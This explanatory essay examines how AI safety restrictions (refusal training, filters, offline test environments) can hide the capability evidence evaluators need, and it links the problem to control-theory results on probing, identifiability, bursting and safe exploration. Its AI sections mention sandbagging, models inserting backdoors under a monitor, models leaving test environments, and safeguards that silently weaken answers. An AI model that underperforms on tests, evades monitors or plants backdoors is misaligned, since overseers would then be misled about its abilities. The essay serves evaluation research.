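# Do safety restrictions deprive evaluators of the evidence they need to verify an AI system?

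## What must an evaluator see in order to verify a system?

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer, a government body or an outside group runs on an AI system to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. The evaluations that matter most for safety test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A safety restriction is anything that limits a system's behaviour for safety, such as training it to decline harmful requests, filtering out dangerous text, or testing it on a machine without an internet connection. Evaluations and restrictions are both meant to improve safety, but they can conflict, because a restriction that stops a system from doing something dangerous may also stop an evaluator from finding out whether it could. Control engineers have studied a version of this problem since about 1960. It arose again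 in AI when evaluators began to look for dangerous abilities in models that developers had already trained to refuse.

Company safety policies and a European Union code of practice now rely on evaluation results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies that METR first examined, in 2024, all used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (at assisting a cyberattack, for example) that could enable severe harm, and committed the company to testing whether a model was approaching them. The EU code is open to makers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI"), and its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to similar evaluations, though the European Commission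 describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The policies and the code work only if a model that scores below a threshold in testing is actually below it.

### How a model comes to refuse

The systems are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, computer code or commands one small piece at a time. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and the model gets most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, from this stage. Nobody writes its abilities in by hand. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes do not know even after testing.

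Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. In its simplest form, the developer supplies good answers, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Refusal training applies such methods to harmful requests, with a polite refusal as the answer to imitate or reward. This directly changes how the model responds to a request, but an evaluator cannot tell from a refusal whether the training also changed the model's ability to do what was asked.

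For testing, developers sometimes keep a helpful-only model, which they train to comply with all requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe it as a version without "harmlessness training".

### Capability and propensity

Capability means what a system can do when it tries under favourable conditions. Propensity means what it tends to do in ordinary conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical definition of capability, under which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. Evaluators observe performance and infer competence, but they have no way to measure a language model's effort. They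 can soundly infer a lack of competence from poor performance only if the system did something like trying, so a refusal is not evidence that the system lacks the capability.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. They start from item response theory, a statistical method for designing and scoring tests of human ability, in which the chance of success at a task is

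P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak, so for propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

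Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the ends of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system takes the 1 per cent chance and a timid one takes the certain $10. Both do worse on average than if they had taken the 50 per cent chance, although either may be able to calculate these averages. If u goes to infinity, so that a system can't have too much of the tendency, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

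Refusal fits this scheme fairly well. A test of hacking skill requires some willingness to hack, so a model with a strong tendency to decline falls outside the band however skilled it is. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize existing tests of propensity for often failing to separate it from capability or refusal mechanisms. For dangerous abilities, the serious mistake is the reverse, when an evaluator takes a refusal for an inability.

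A safety decision needs evidence of both capabilities and propensities, because harm requires an ability and something that leads to its use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates misuse by people from harm that a system causes when it acts autonomously. In misuse, a person supplies the bad intention, so the evaluator mainly wants to know what that person could get out of the model. An autonomous system can cause harm that nobody asked for, so its own tendencies matter a great deal. The European code lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk, with a third list for circumstances such as the model's access to tools and the level of human oversight. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the evasion of human oversight, and the propensities include lawlessness and a tendency to use capabilities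 in harmful ways. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests built around this distinction, examines what models would do if given dangerous tools, rather than what they can do.

The two kinds of evidence do not always matter equally. Solid proof that a system lacks a dangerous ability would make its propensities in that area irrelevant, which is why developers would like such proof. If the system has the ability, the case for release has to rest on its propensities and the restrictions placed on it.

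### From a test to a release decision

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. In its example, a company uses a model to write software and fears that the model will plant backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program.

The evaluators first choose a risk metric, a number that tracks the harm they care about. In the example, it is proportional to the number of backdoors the model inserts over the whole period of its use. They then build a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous activity but can be run safely. Here it is a set of programming problems in which the model is to insert a backdoor while a monitor watches. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that directly exploring a model's capability to cause large-scale harm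 would itself be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart note that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if success on it is necessary for success at the real task, since the model might otherwise reach the dangerous result by another route.

The third step is elicitation, which is any procedure meant to get the model's best possible performance on the task. In the backdoor example, a red team (people who play the adversary) prompts the model to carry out promising attacks. More generally, UK AISI's methods include rewording the instructions, adjusting how varied the output is, fine-tuning on similar tasks and getting around the developer's safeguards. It also uses scaffolding, software around the model that lets it browse the internet, handle files or work through a problem in repeated rounds.

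In the last step, extrapolation, the evaluators use the proxy results to estimate a bound on the original risk metric. If the model can do the proxy tasks, the company withholds it or addresses the risk before release. If it cannot, the usual conclusion is that the model is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart object that this conclusion depends on assumptions developers seldom state: that the evaluators thought of all the relevant threats, that the proxies are valid, and that the elicitation was adequate.

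A refusal distorts an evaluation at the elicitation step, and the distortion is easy to miss in the final estimate. Suppose the model declines every request to insert a backdoor. The evaluators record zero backdoors and extrapolate to a low estimate, even though they have never observed how skilled the model is at the task.

### Why failure proves less than success

When a system completes a task, the evaluator has a lower bound on its capability, but two errors can inflate that bound. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, and UK AISI warns that evaluators overestimate capability when they use the same tasks for elicitation and for the test, so it keeps the two sets apart. If evaluators rule out these errors, one success proves that the system has the ability, though not that it can use it reliably. The best observed result is not an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart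 write that performance in the real world may be considerably higher than in a controlled test, because the proxies may be too narrow or an open setting may allow approaches that nobody tried.

An upper bound is a level that the system is shown not to exceed, and a string of failures does not supply one by itself. Some simple arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. Let t be the share of trials in which the system makes a real attempt, and p its chance of success when it does. The success rate that an evaluator sees is then

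s = t × p.

After 100 independent trials without a success, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that s is below about 3 per cent, but can say almost nothing about p. A model that makes a real attempt in only 2 per cent of trials (t = 0.02) and succeeds in 90 per cent of those (p = 0.9) would still fail all 100 trials about one time in six. More trials of the same kind will narrow the estimate of s but will not separate p from t. To separate them, the evaluator needs to raise t, or at least measure it.

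An evaluator can count open refusals. If a model refuses in 98 of 100 attempts, the evaluator knows that only two attempts are left to judge from, and that the refused questions may well have been the dangerous ones. Sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test without saying so, leaves no refusals to count. A restriction that weakens answers without notice might have the same effect. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* criticises Anthropic for a mechanism of this kind, which limits the model's effectiveness on certain AI research requests. A user who gets a mediocre answer cannot tell whether the model could have done better.

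A claim that a system cannot do something always needs an argument that the evaluators tried hard enough to make it succeed. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can supply that argument. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on the risk metric. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations within the current paradigm cannot establish upper bounds, because further training, better scaffolding or a new way of using the model could turn a failure into a success. The two sides disagree less about misuse, where evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Both accept that this is possible in principle. The standard is much higher for an autonomous system, which might use abilities that no human tester found.

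On this argument, evaluators must at least state how they tested the system. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about the testing configuration. "The model failed" then means "the model failed with these prompts, tools and restrictions".

### Where restrictions act

The main restriction within the model itself is refusal training. It works through the weights, so an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot switch it off. It can keep the evaluator from seeing how well the model would have done a task it refuses.

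Other restrictions operate outside the model. A classifier is a separate filter that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs of a deployed model, so an evaluator may receive no answer either because the model never produced one or because the filter withheld it. A company that monitors how people use its model may also cut off a tester whose requests resemble an attacker's. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on a deployed model can hide its maximum capability, and that caps on the number of requests may leave an evaluator with too few trials for a statistically meaningful result. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation begins, can also contain a constraint that an evaluator could mistake for a lack of ability.

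Safety restrictions can also apply to the test environment. Evaluators may cut the internet connection, take away tools or isolate the machine so that the model can't affect the outside world. They then learn what the model can do under those restrictions, which may be much less than it could do with a search engine and network access. They also learn less about propensity, because they can't observe whether the model would leave the test environment if it had a way out.

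An evaluator needs to see more than one version of a system. UK AISI asks for the helpful-only model alongside the version the public will get, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning. The helpful-only model is the better guide to capability, but evaluators have to test the public version to learn how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* similarly calls for evaluation teams to have, as appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations and enough engineering support to catch refusals that make the system look less capable than it is.

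Each of these requests requires removing a protection, at least temporarily and for someone. How much evidence do the restrictions withhold, and can an evaluator recover it without creating the danger they are meant to prevent?

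## Why does controlling a system well make it harder to learn what it is?

A controller measures how a system, such as a ship or a furnace, is behaving and adjusts an input, such as a rudder or a fuel valve, to keep the system near a target. This limits the system's behaviour, which can hide facts about the system, and for simple systems an engineer can calculate exactly which ones. *Adaptive control & identification* (Polderman, 1989) defines adaptive control as the control of a system whose laws the engineer does not completely know. An adaptive controller usually has to estimate those laws from the system's behaviour while steering it. Good control makes this harder because it removes the variation in behaviour that estimation needs.

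### Steering and probing

Feldbaum introduced the idea of dual control, in which each action both steers a system and yields information about it, in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). Åström summarizes this idea in the lecture *Adaptive Control* (2018) as "Control should be probing as well as directing". Feldbaum derived a general algorithm for the best controller in *Dual control theory. II* (1960) and extended it to systems with memory and several inputs and outputs in *Dual control theory. IV* (1961).

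Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* gives an example in which a controller cannot steer without probing. An antenna has to point at a target, and the only measurement is signal strength, which gives the size of the pointing error but not its direction. Because the controller gets no evidence about the direction until it moves, it has to turn the antenna one way and check whether the signal improves, although the first turn may well make the error larger.

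Uncertainty can also be a reason to do less. If an engineer doesn't know how strongly a valve acts, opening it wide is risky. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, mathematically separate two influences that this uncertainty has on the input. Caution makes the input smaller, while probing makes it larger or more varied so that the result will improve later estimates.

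### Three systems that look the same under control

The conflict already appears in about the smallest system one can write down:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise.

Here y is the deviation from the target (degrees too hot or too cold, say), u is the input, and t counts time steps. The number a is the share of a deviation that persists to the next step if nobody intervenes, and b is the strength of the input. Suppose a controller applies the fixed rule u = −k·y, which pushes back in proportion to the deviation. The number k is its gain. Substituting the rule into the equation gives

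y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + noise.

The two unknowns now appear only in the combination a − bk. While the rule stays in place, an observer who records y and u can estimate only that combination. The table shows three systems that have the same value of a − bk when k = 1. Each entry is the factor by which a deviation shrinks or grows in one step, ignoring noise.

| a | b | With k = 1 | With k = 0.5 | With no controller |
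|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

With k = 1, the records of these systems are statistically identical. If someone removes the controller, a deviation of 1 falls to about 0.35 after ten steps when a = 0.9, practically disappears when a = 0.6, and grows to about 29 when a = 1.4. The engineer therefore has no evidence about whether the plant is safe without its controller, however well the plant has been running.

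A longer record doesn't separate a from b. A million observations would determine a − b to within about 0.001, but every pair on the line a = b + 0.4 would still fit. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) describes the same ambiguity for systems with many variables, where matrices A and B replace a and b. If the rule is u = Kx, where x is the list of measured quantities, then for any matrix Δ the system (A − ΔK, B + Δ) behaves exactly like (A, B) under that rule. With ten measured quantities and three inputs, A and B hold 130 unknown numbers, and the fixed rule leaves 30 of them undetermined.

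Polderman gives an example in which a controller works perfectly despite being based on a false belief. The system has no noise, and the engineer knows that (a, b) is either (2, 2) or (1, 1). The true value is (1, 1), but the engineer guesses (2, 2). If the guess were right, the input u = −y would bring the output to zero. The same input also works for the true system, so the output goes to zero at the first step and stays there, and no later observation can show the engineer that the guess was wrong.

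### Persistency of excitation

Engineers have a precise condition for data that can settle the matter. Write φ(t) for the column of the two signals, (y(t), u(t)). The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time s,

Σ φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ ≥ αI, with the sum running from t = s to t = s + N − 1.

Each φφᵀ is a two-by-two matrix with y² and u² on the diagonal and yu in the other two places, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for any combination v₁y + v₂u with v₁² + v₂² = 1, the sum of its squares over the window is at least α. So y and u must move by a minimum amount in every direction of the plane, and they must keep doing so because a system can change after a single informative experiment.

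Under the fixed rule, φ = y·(1, −k), so all the data lie on one line in the plane. The summed matrix is Σy² times the matrix with rows (1, −k) and (−k, k²). Its determinant is (Σy²)²·(k² − k²) = 0, so the matrix is singular and no positive α exists. The data give no information in the direction (k, 1), because k·y + u = 0 at every step. Raising a by kδ and b by δ therefore changes no prediction. For example, with k = 1 and δ = 0.5, the pairs (a, b) = (0.9, 0.5) and (1.4, 1.0) give the same predictions.

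One remedy is to add a small random signal r to the input, so that u = −ky + r. The system then follows

y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + b·r(t) + noise,

and the response to r gives b on its own. A pulse of r = 1 raises the next output by 0.5, 0.2 or 1.0 on average in the three systems. The determinant becomes Σy²·Σr² − (Σyr)², which is positive unless r happens to be proportional to y throughout the window.

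The engineer can also find a and b by switching to a second gain. Suppose the factor is 0.4 with k = 1 and 0.65 with k = 0.5. Then a − b = 0.4 and a − 0.5b = 0.65, and the only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. To satisfy the condition in every window, the engineer must keep alternating between the gains.

Weakening the controller is more dangerous in some of the possible systems than in others. At k = 0.5 the system (1.4, 1.0) is still stable, but it returns to its target slowly, and the average square of its output is more than four times as large as at k = 1. At k = 0.3 its factor is 1.1 and deviations grow. The engineer ran the experiment to find out whether the system was of this kind, so nobody could have ruled the danger out beforehand. (Exploration under hard safety limits is a subject of its own.)

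### How caution stops learning

Feedback that is too regular hides the system's laws, but an adaptive controller may also push too little. Åström's lecture works through a case with a = 1 and an unknown b:

y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t).

The noise e has variance σ². The controller's knowledge of b takes the form of a bell curve with mean m and variance P, so P measures its uncertainty. Suppose it chooses u to make the next output as small as possible on average. The expected square is

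(y + mu)² + P·u² + σ².

The first part is the expected miss, the second is a penalty for acting through an uncertain b, and the third is noise that the controller can't affect. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives m(y + mu) + Pu = 0, and hence

u = −m·y/(m² + P).

This is the cautious controller. When P = 0 it becomes u = −y/m, the certainty-equivalence controller, which treats the estimate as the truth.

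The observation that follows updates the uncertainty according to

P(new) = σ²P/(σ² + u²P).

If u is zero, P does not change. The size of the input therefore determines how much the controller learns, and P in turn limits the size of the input. The next table uses m = 0.5, y = 1 and σ = 1.

| P before | Cautious input | P after it | Certainty-equivalence input | P after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
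| 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.20 | −2 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.86 | −2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.12 | 3.79 | −2 | 0.24 |
| 25 | −0.02 | 24.76 | −2 | 0.25 |

The cautious controller learns least when it is most uncertain. Its choice is still correct for the next step alone. At P = 4, the expected square of the next output is 1.94 under caution and 17 under certainty equivalence. But doing nothing would give 2, so the cautious controller is hardly controlling the system, and one step later it is almost as uncertain as before.

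The problem gets worse if b also drifts over time. If the drift adds 0.3 to P at each step, a controller that starts at P = 4 lowers it to 3.79, but the drift then raises it to 4.09, so the same deviation produces an even smaller input. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, and Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971) gave an early account of it. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of course slides, recommends cautious controllers for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters and calls them unsuitable for general time-varying ones.

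The turn-off can end on its own. While the input is near zero, noise moves y uncorrected, and eventually the deviation becomes large. At y = 10 and P = 4, the cautious input is −1.18, which reduces P to 0.61 in one step. The controller learns enough from this step, but only because the output first grew to ten times its earlier size.

### When an experiment pays

A controller that looks further ahead can take into account the value of what it will learn. Bar-Shalom and Tse split the expected cost of an input into three terms: the cost without uncertainty, a caution term and a probing term. In their example, a larger input increases the caution term and decreases the probing term. The best input minimises the sum of the three terms.

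They tested this on a system with two decisions to make, averaging 10,000 simulated runs for each method. Two of their cases differ only in the initial estimate of b, which has a variance of 0.5 in both. When the estimate is −0.5, certainty equivalence gives a first input of 5.30 and an average cost of 17.18. The optimal first input is 2.46, with a cost of 12.50, and caution accounts for most of that improvement. When the estimate is zero, it doesn't indicate which way the input pushes. Certainty equivalence, a cautious method and two algorithms designed to learn all give a first input of exactly zero, with a cost of 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse's algorithm, which assigns value to information, gives an input of 2.40 and a cost of 18.70. The optimal input is 1.67, with a cost of 17.60.

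These results don't support probing as a general rule. Caution was the stronger influence in six of the seven cases, and in one of those the probing algorithm did slightly worse than certainty equivalence. The test probably understated the benefit of probing, though, because with only two decisions an experiment had little time to improve later control. The exception was the case with a zero estimate, where the controller would have learned nothing without deliberate probing. In the other cases, its ordinary control actions also produced information.

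In principle, Feldbaum's formulation determines the right amount of probing. It includes the controller's knowledge in the state of the system, so the state in the case above is y, m and P. The controller then works backwards from the end with the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the lowest achievable sum of immediate loss and expected future loss. An input that reduces P leads to a better state, so the calculation accounts for information without needing a separate term for it. With more unknowns, however, the controller's knowledge becomes a probability distribution over many dimensions, and the calculation becomes too large. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, reported that nobody had yet solved a realistic problem this way. Åström's lecture does give a numerical solution for the system with one unknown, b, on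 a grid of 128 by 128 points, so Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, slightly overstates the difficulty in calling the problem computationally intractable "even in the simplest cases".

*Adaptive dual control* (2002), an encyclopedia chapter, describes practical designs that take a shortcut by adding a term for the quality of the parameter estimates to the controller's cost function, which gives some weight to informative inputs. Cai and Ydstie, in *Dual Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Disturbances*, simulated a controller of this type on the system y(t+1) = ay + bu + noise, with true values a = 1 and b = 2 and starting estimates of 3 and 6. A certainty-equivalence controller drove its input to the permitted limits, which made the output spike, and its estimates then came close to the true values. The dual controller kept the output about as steady as a controller with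 perfect knowledge would have, but its estimates never converged to the true values.

A dual controller gathers information only as long as more of it would improve control. Someone who wants to know a and b for another reason, such as predicting what the plant would do on its own, can't rely on even a good dual controller to find out.

### Bursting

An unidentified system may run quietly for a long time and then fail. For example, a controller for the system with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 might continually update its estimates â and b̂ and set its gain to k = (â − 0.4)/b̂, which would give a factor of 0.4 if the estimates were right. The gain is 1 at the true values, but also at every other pair of estimates with â = b̂ + 0.4, and while k = 1 all of these pairs fit the data equally well. Small disturbances can push the estimates along this line with no sign of it in the output or the gain.

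Suppose the estimates reach â = 0.42 and b̂ = 0.02. The gain is still 1 and the plant still runs well. If a further disturbance then raises â by 0.08, to 0.50, the gain jumps to 0.10/0.02 = 5. The real system's output is now multiplied by 0.9 − 0.5·5 = −1.6 at each step, so it changes sign and grows by 60 per cent each time. At the true estimates, the same error of 0.08 would have raised the gain only to 1.16, which would have done no harm.

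The failure provides the missing data: with k = 5, the measurements give a − 5b = −1.6, which together with a − b = 0.4 determines a and b. The estimates then return to their true values, control recovers, the signals become quiet, and the drift can begin again. Engineers call these episodes bursts. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes bursting among the failures that engineers had to explain and learn to prevent before anyone could have confidence in adaptive control.

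Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that the problem affects a wide class of algorithms. The proof rests on a simple construction. Suppose an estimate is wrong by 1, and the signal that would expose the error never exceeds 0.01. The prediction is then off by at most 0.01, and a disturbance of that size can make the wrong value fit the data perfectly. If the signal later rises to 10, the prediction error jumps to 10. Making the disturbance smaller doesn't help, because it can still hide the same error if the signal is also smaller. The worst prediction error depends on the size of the signal and the range of parameters the engineer considered possible.

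A slow change in the system has the same effect. During a quiet period, the true parameters can move in a direction that produces no prediction error, and Tsakalis describes the estimator as "blind" to this. A partial remedy is a dead zone, which stops the updating whenever the prediction error is below a threshold, so that noise can't push the estimates around. This helps if the system is constant, but if it is changing, the true parameters can drift away from the estimates while the updating is off.

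Average performance gives little warning of any of this. Tsakalis notes that theorems about adaptive controllers typically bound the root-mean-square error, which is an average over time, and that the peak error may be far larger. Suppose an output usually has a mean square of 1 but reaches a size of 10 for five steps in every 100,000. Its overall mean square is only half a per cent higher than that of an output that never bursts.

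### What probing costs

A random signal added to the input would prevent the drift, but it disturbs the output that the controller is meant to keep steady. In the system with a = 0.9, b = 0.5, k = 1 and noise of variance 1, if the added signal has variance s², the standard error of the estimate of b after N steps is about 1/(s√N). An accuracy of 0.05 therefore takes 400/s² steps. With s = 1, the experiment takes 400 steps, during which the mean square of the output is 25 per cent higher than normal. With s = 0.1, the increase is only 0.25 per cent, but the experiment takes 40,000 steps. The increase in the squared output, summed over all the steps, is about 119 in both cases, so a weaker signal lengthens the experiment without reducing the total disturbance.

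This fixed cost per unit of information largely explains why, in linear-quadratic control, even the best adaptive controller's regret grows with the square root of time. In that setting the system is linear, as here, and the cost at each step is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the input. Regret is the total cost over T steps minus the total under the best fixed rule, chosen with full knowledge of the system. Learning the unknown direction to within an error ε adds about c₁/ε² to the regret, and controlling the system with that error adds about c₂ε² per step, or c₂Tε² in all, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The sum is smallest when ε² = √(c₁/(c₂T)), where it equals 2√(c₁c₂T).

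Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Some researchers had hoped that regret would grow only logarithmically in T, as it does in many similar learning problems. The proof uses the family of systems that are indistinguishable under one rule. Each has a different optimal rule, so a controller that does well on all of them must tell them apart, which requires departing from the rule that is best for the system it is controlling. The full bound is proportional to √(d_u²·d_x·T), up to logarithmic factors, where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x the number of state variables.

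They also show that the simplest method of exploration achieves the bound. The controller acts on its current estimates and adds random noise to the input, with a variance that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the elapsed time. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, total regret grows about tenfold, but average regret per step falls to about a tenth. If a plant runs long enough, probing therefore adds little to its average regret. However, the theorem assumes that the engineer starts with a rule known to keep the system stable. It also sums regret over time, so it would not suit a plant in which a single large deviation destroys the equipment.

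Although probing has drawbacks, it can also help keep a system stable. Rantzer defines a numerical excitation level, similar to α above, and proves that a controller with an explicit exploration term remains stable despite some unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour that its equations leave out. The amount it can tolerate is at least proportional to the excitation level.

### When ordinary operating data are enough

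Regret grows like the square root of T when the engineer knows neither a nor b, or when only b is unknown but the best k is close to zero. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, found two situations in which regret grows only like the square of the logarithm of T. In the first, the engineer knows B, and the system's natural noise provides all the exploration needed. For example, if b = 0.5, a factor of 0.4 at k = 1 gives a = 0.9. In the second, the engineer knows A and the best rule makes real use of every input. If a = 0.9, the same factor gives b = (0.9 − 0.4)/k, provided k isn't close to zero.

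If k is close to zero, the controller barely acts and learns almost nothing about what its actions do. Cassel and colleagues prove that regret then grows with the square root of time again, even when the system has one input and one output and a is known exactly. Outside knowledge can therefore replace probing only if it distinguishes between the systems that look alike. A manufacturer's specification for the strength of a valve might do this, but data from another year of normal operation would not.

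The data can also have enough variety if the controller doesn't set u to a fixed multiple of the current output y. For example, if u also depends on the previous output, the points (u, y) no longer lie on a single line. If operators often change the target, those changes act like the added signal r.

The engineer doesn't always need the missing knowledge. Polderman calls it conflux when failure to identify the system doesn't obstruct control, and conflict when it does. Suppose the aim is to make deviations shrink by a factor of 0.4. All three systems in the first table need k = 1 for that, so the engineer doesn't need to know which one is there. Now suppose the aim is to minimise the long-run average of y² + u². The best gains are then about 0.62 for (0.9, 0.5), 0.17 for (0.6, 0.2) and 0.99 for (1.4, 1.0). A gain of k = 1 may be nearly optimal or about six times too high, and the engineer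 can't tell which from the controller's own records. An engineer who guessed (0.6, 0.2) and reduced the gain to 0.17 would make (1.4, 1.0) unstable.

Gevers makes the strongest case for collecting data while a system is under control. According to Gevers, many industrial engineers disliked disconnecting the controller but believed that a valid experiment required it. Research in the 1990s showed that for most control purposes they should leave it connected. That research aimed to produce a better controller, and a model is good enough for that if it behaves like the real system when both have the new controller attached. Since the new controller doesn't exist before the model does, engineers work in rounds, collecting data under the current controller, improving the controller a little and collecting again. Gevers cautions that these rounds don't always converge to a stable system.

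One of Gevers's examples also shows the limit of such data. Given a constant input, the true system's output rises and then levels off (1/(s + 1), in engineers' notation), while the model's output rises for ever (1/s). Under strong feedback with gain K, the two become K/(s + 1 + K) and K/(s + K), which are nearly the same when K is large. The model is therefore acceptable for designing a high-gain controller, but it is badly wrong about what the system would do with the controller disconnected.

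## Can a system be explored without leaving its safe region?

In some industrial plants, a single bad experiment can wreck the equipment. A chemical reactor, for example, must stay below a critical temperature in every trial, including those run only to gather information. Engineers can still experiment under such a limit if they know something in advance about how quickly conditions can worsen. They then use earlier measurements to prove that each setting is safe before they try it.

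### Certified steps

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. An engineer wants to find the setting x with the highest value of an unknown function f, but may only try settings where f(x) is at least some threshold h. The engineer knows one safe setting to start from, and also knows that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. A measurement at x then certifies another setting x′ as safe if

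f(x) − L·|x′ − x| ≥ h.

Suppose that a point x is safe if f(x) ≥ 0, that f never rises or falls with a slope steeper than 2, and that f(0) = 1. Even if f falls as steeply as it can, it doesn't reach zero before x = 0.5, so every point within 0.5 of the start is safe. The engineer moves to 0.5 and measures again. If f(0.5) = 0.8, the safe stretch grows by 0.8/2 = 0.4, to 0.9. If f(0.5) = 0.1, it grows only to 0.55.

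Suppose that f actually falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to zero at x = 1, stays negative until x = 2, and then climbs to 3 at x = 4. If the engineer always measures at the edge of the stretch certified as safe, the measurements move to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, halving the remaining distance to 1 each time. The engineer never enters the dip, but also never finds the second safe region, where f peaks at 3. No certificate can reach across the dip, because the slope limit keeps each one short of the nearest unsafe point. If the engineer can adjust several settings at once, the algorithm can sometimes go around a dip, but only if there is a safe route.

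Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate of f and a confidence interval at every point. It uses the lower end of the interval in place of f(x) when it certifies neighbours. It then measures the certified point with the widest interval among those that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and, after enough measurements, the setting it recommends is within ε of the best reachable one. A setting is reachable if repeated certification steps lead to it from the starting point when the engineer knows each value only to within ε. In the example with ε = 0.1, the steps stop at x = 0.9. The points between 0.9 and 1 are safe, but no algorithm with that accuracy could establish this. Sui and colleagues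 conclude that no safe algorithm can be expected to find the overall best setting. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this restriction by assuming a richer set of safe starting points, which requires the engineer to know more at the outset.

In simulations, Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 random functions, from 100 safe starting points on each, and compared it with a standard algorithm that ignores the safety threshold. On average, the standard algorithm found better settings than the best one reachable without leaving the safe region. But it also tried a number of unsafe settings, which SafeOpt very rarely did.

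All of this depends on L. If the true slope could be as steep as 4, f might reach zero at x = 0.25, and the trial at 0.5 that the engineer thought safe might return −1. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants of SafeOpt compute the safe set without any slope limit. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, says that most practical applications set the width of the confidence interval by rule of thumb, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantee. The review cites one application that reported safety violations because its statistical model had the wrong settings. Engineers have still used these methods on quadrotors and walking robots, so they are useful as a precaution even where the proof doesn't apply. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) points out that the methods work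 for only a few adjustable parameters.

### Probing within limits

SafeOpt chooses between settings, but an engineer who wants to identify a moving system has to vary its input continually, and can do this safely by limiting the size of the variation. *Persistently Exciting Tube MPC* (2015) builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first. The method splits the input into a regulating part and a small probing part, and treats the probing as a disturbance of known maximum size. The controller plans a path for an undisturbed version of the system, and the real system stays within a band around that path (the "tube"). The planned path has to meet tighter limits than the real ones, so the real system never crosses the real limits. An extra constraint makes the probing varied enough for persistency of excitation.

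The three systems that looked identical under the rule u = −y make the arithmetic simple. With a probing signal r they all follow

y(t+1) = 0.4·y(t) + b·r(t) + noise,

where b is 0.5, 0.2 or 1.0. Suppose the output must stay between −1 and 1 and the noise never exceeds 0.12 in size. If r never exceeds ρ, an output that starts within (bρ + 0.12)/0.6 of zero stays there. The engineer doesn't know b and must plan for the largest value, 1.0, which allows ρ up to 0.48. Someone who already knew that b was 0.5 could probe twice as hard.

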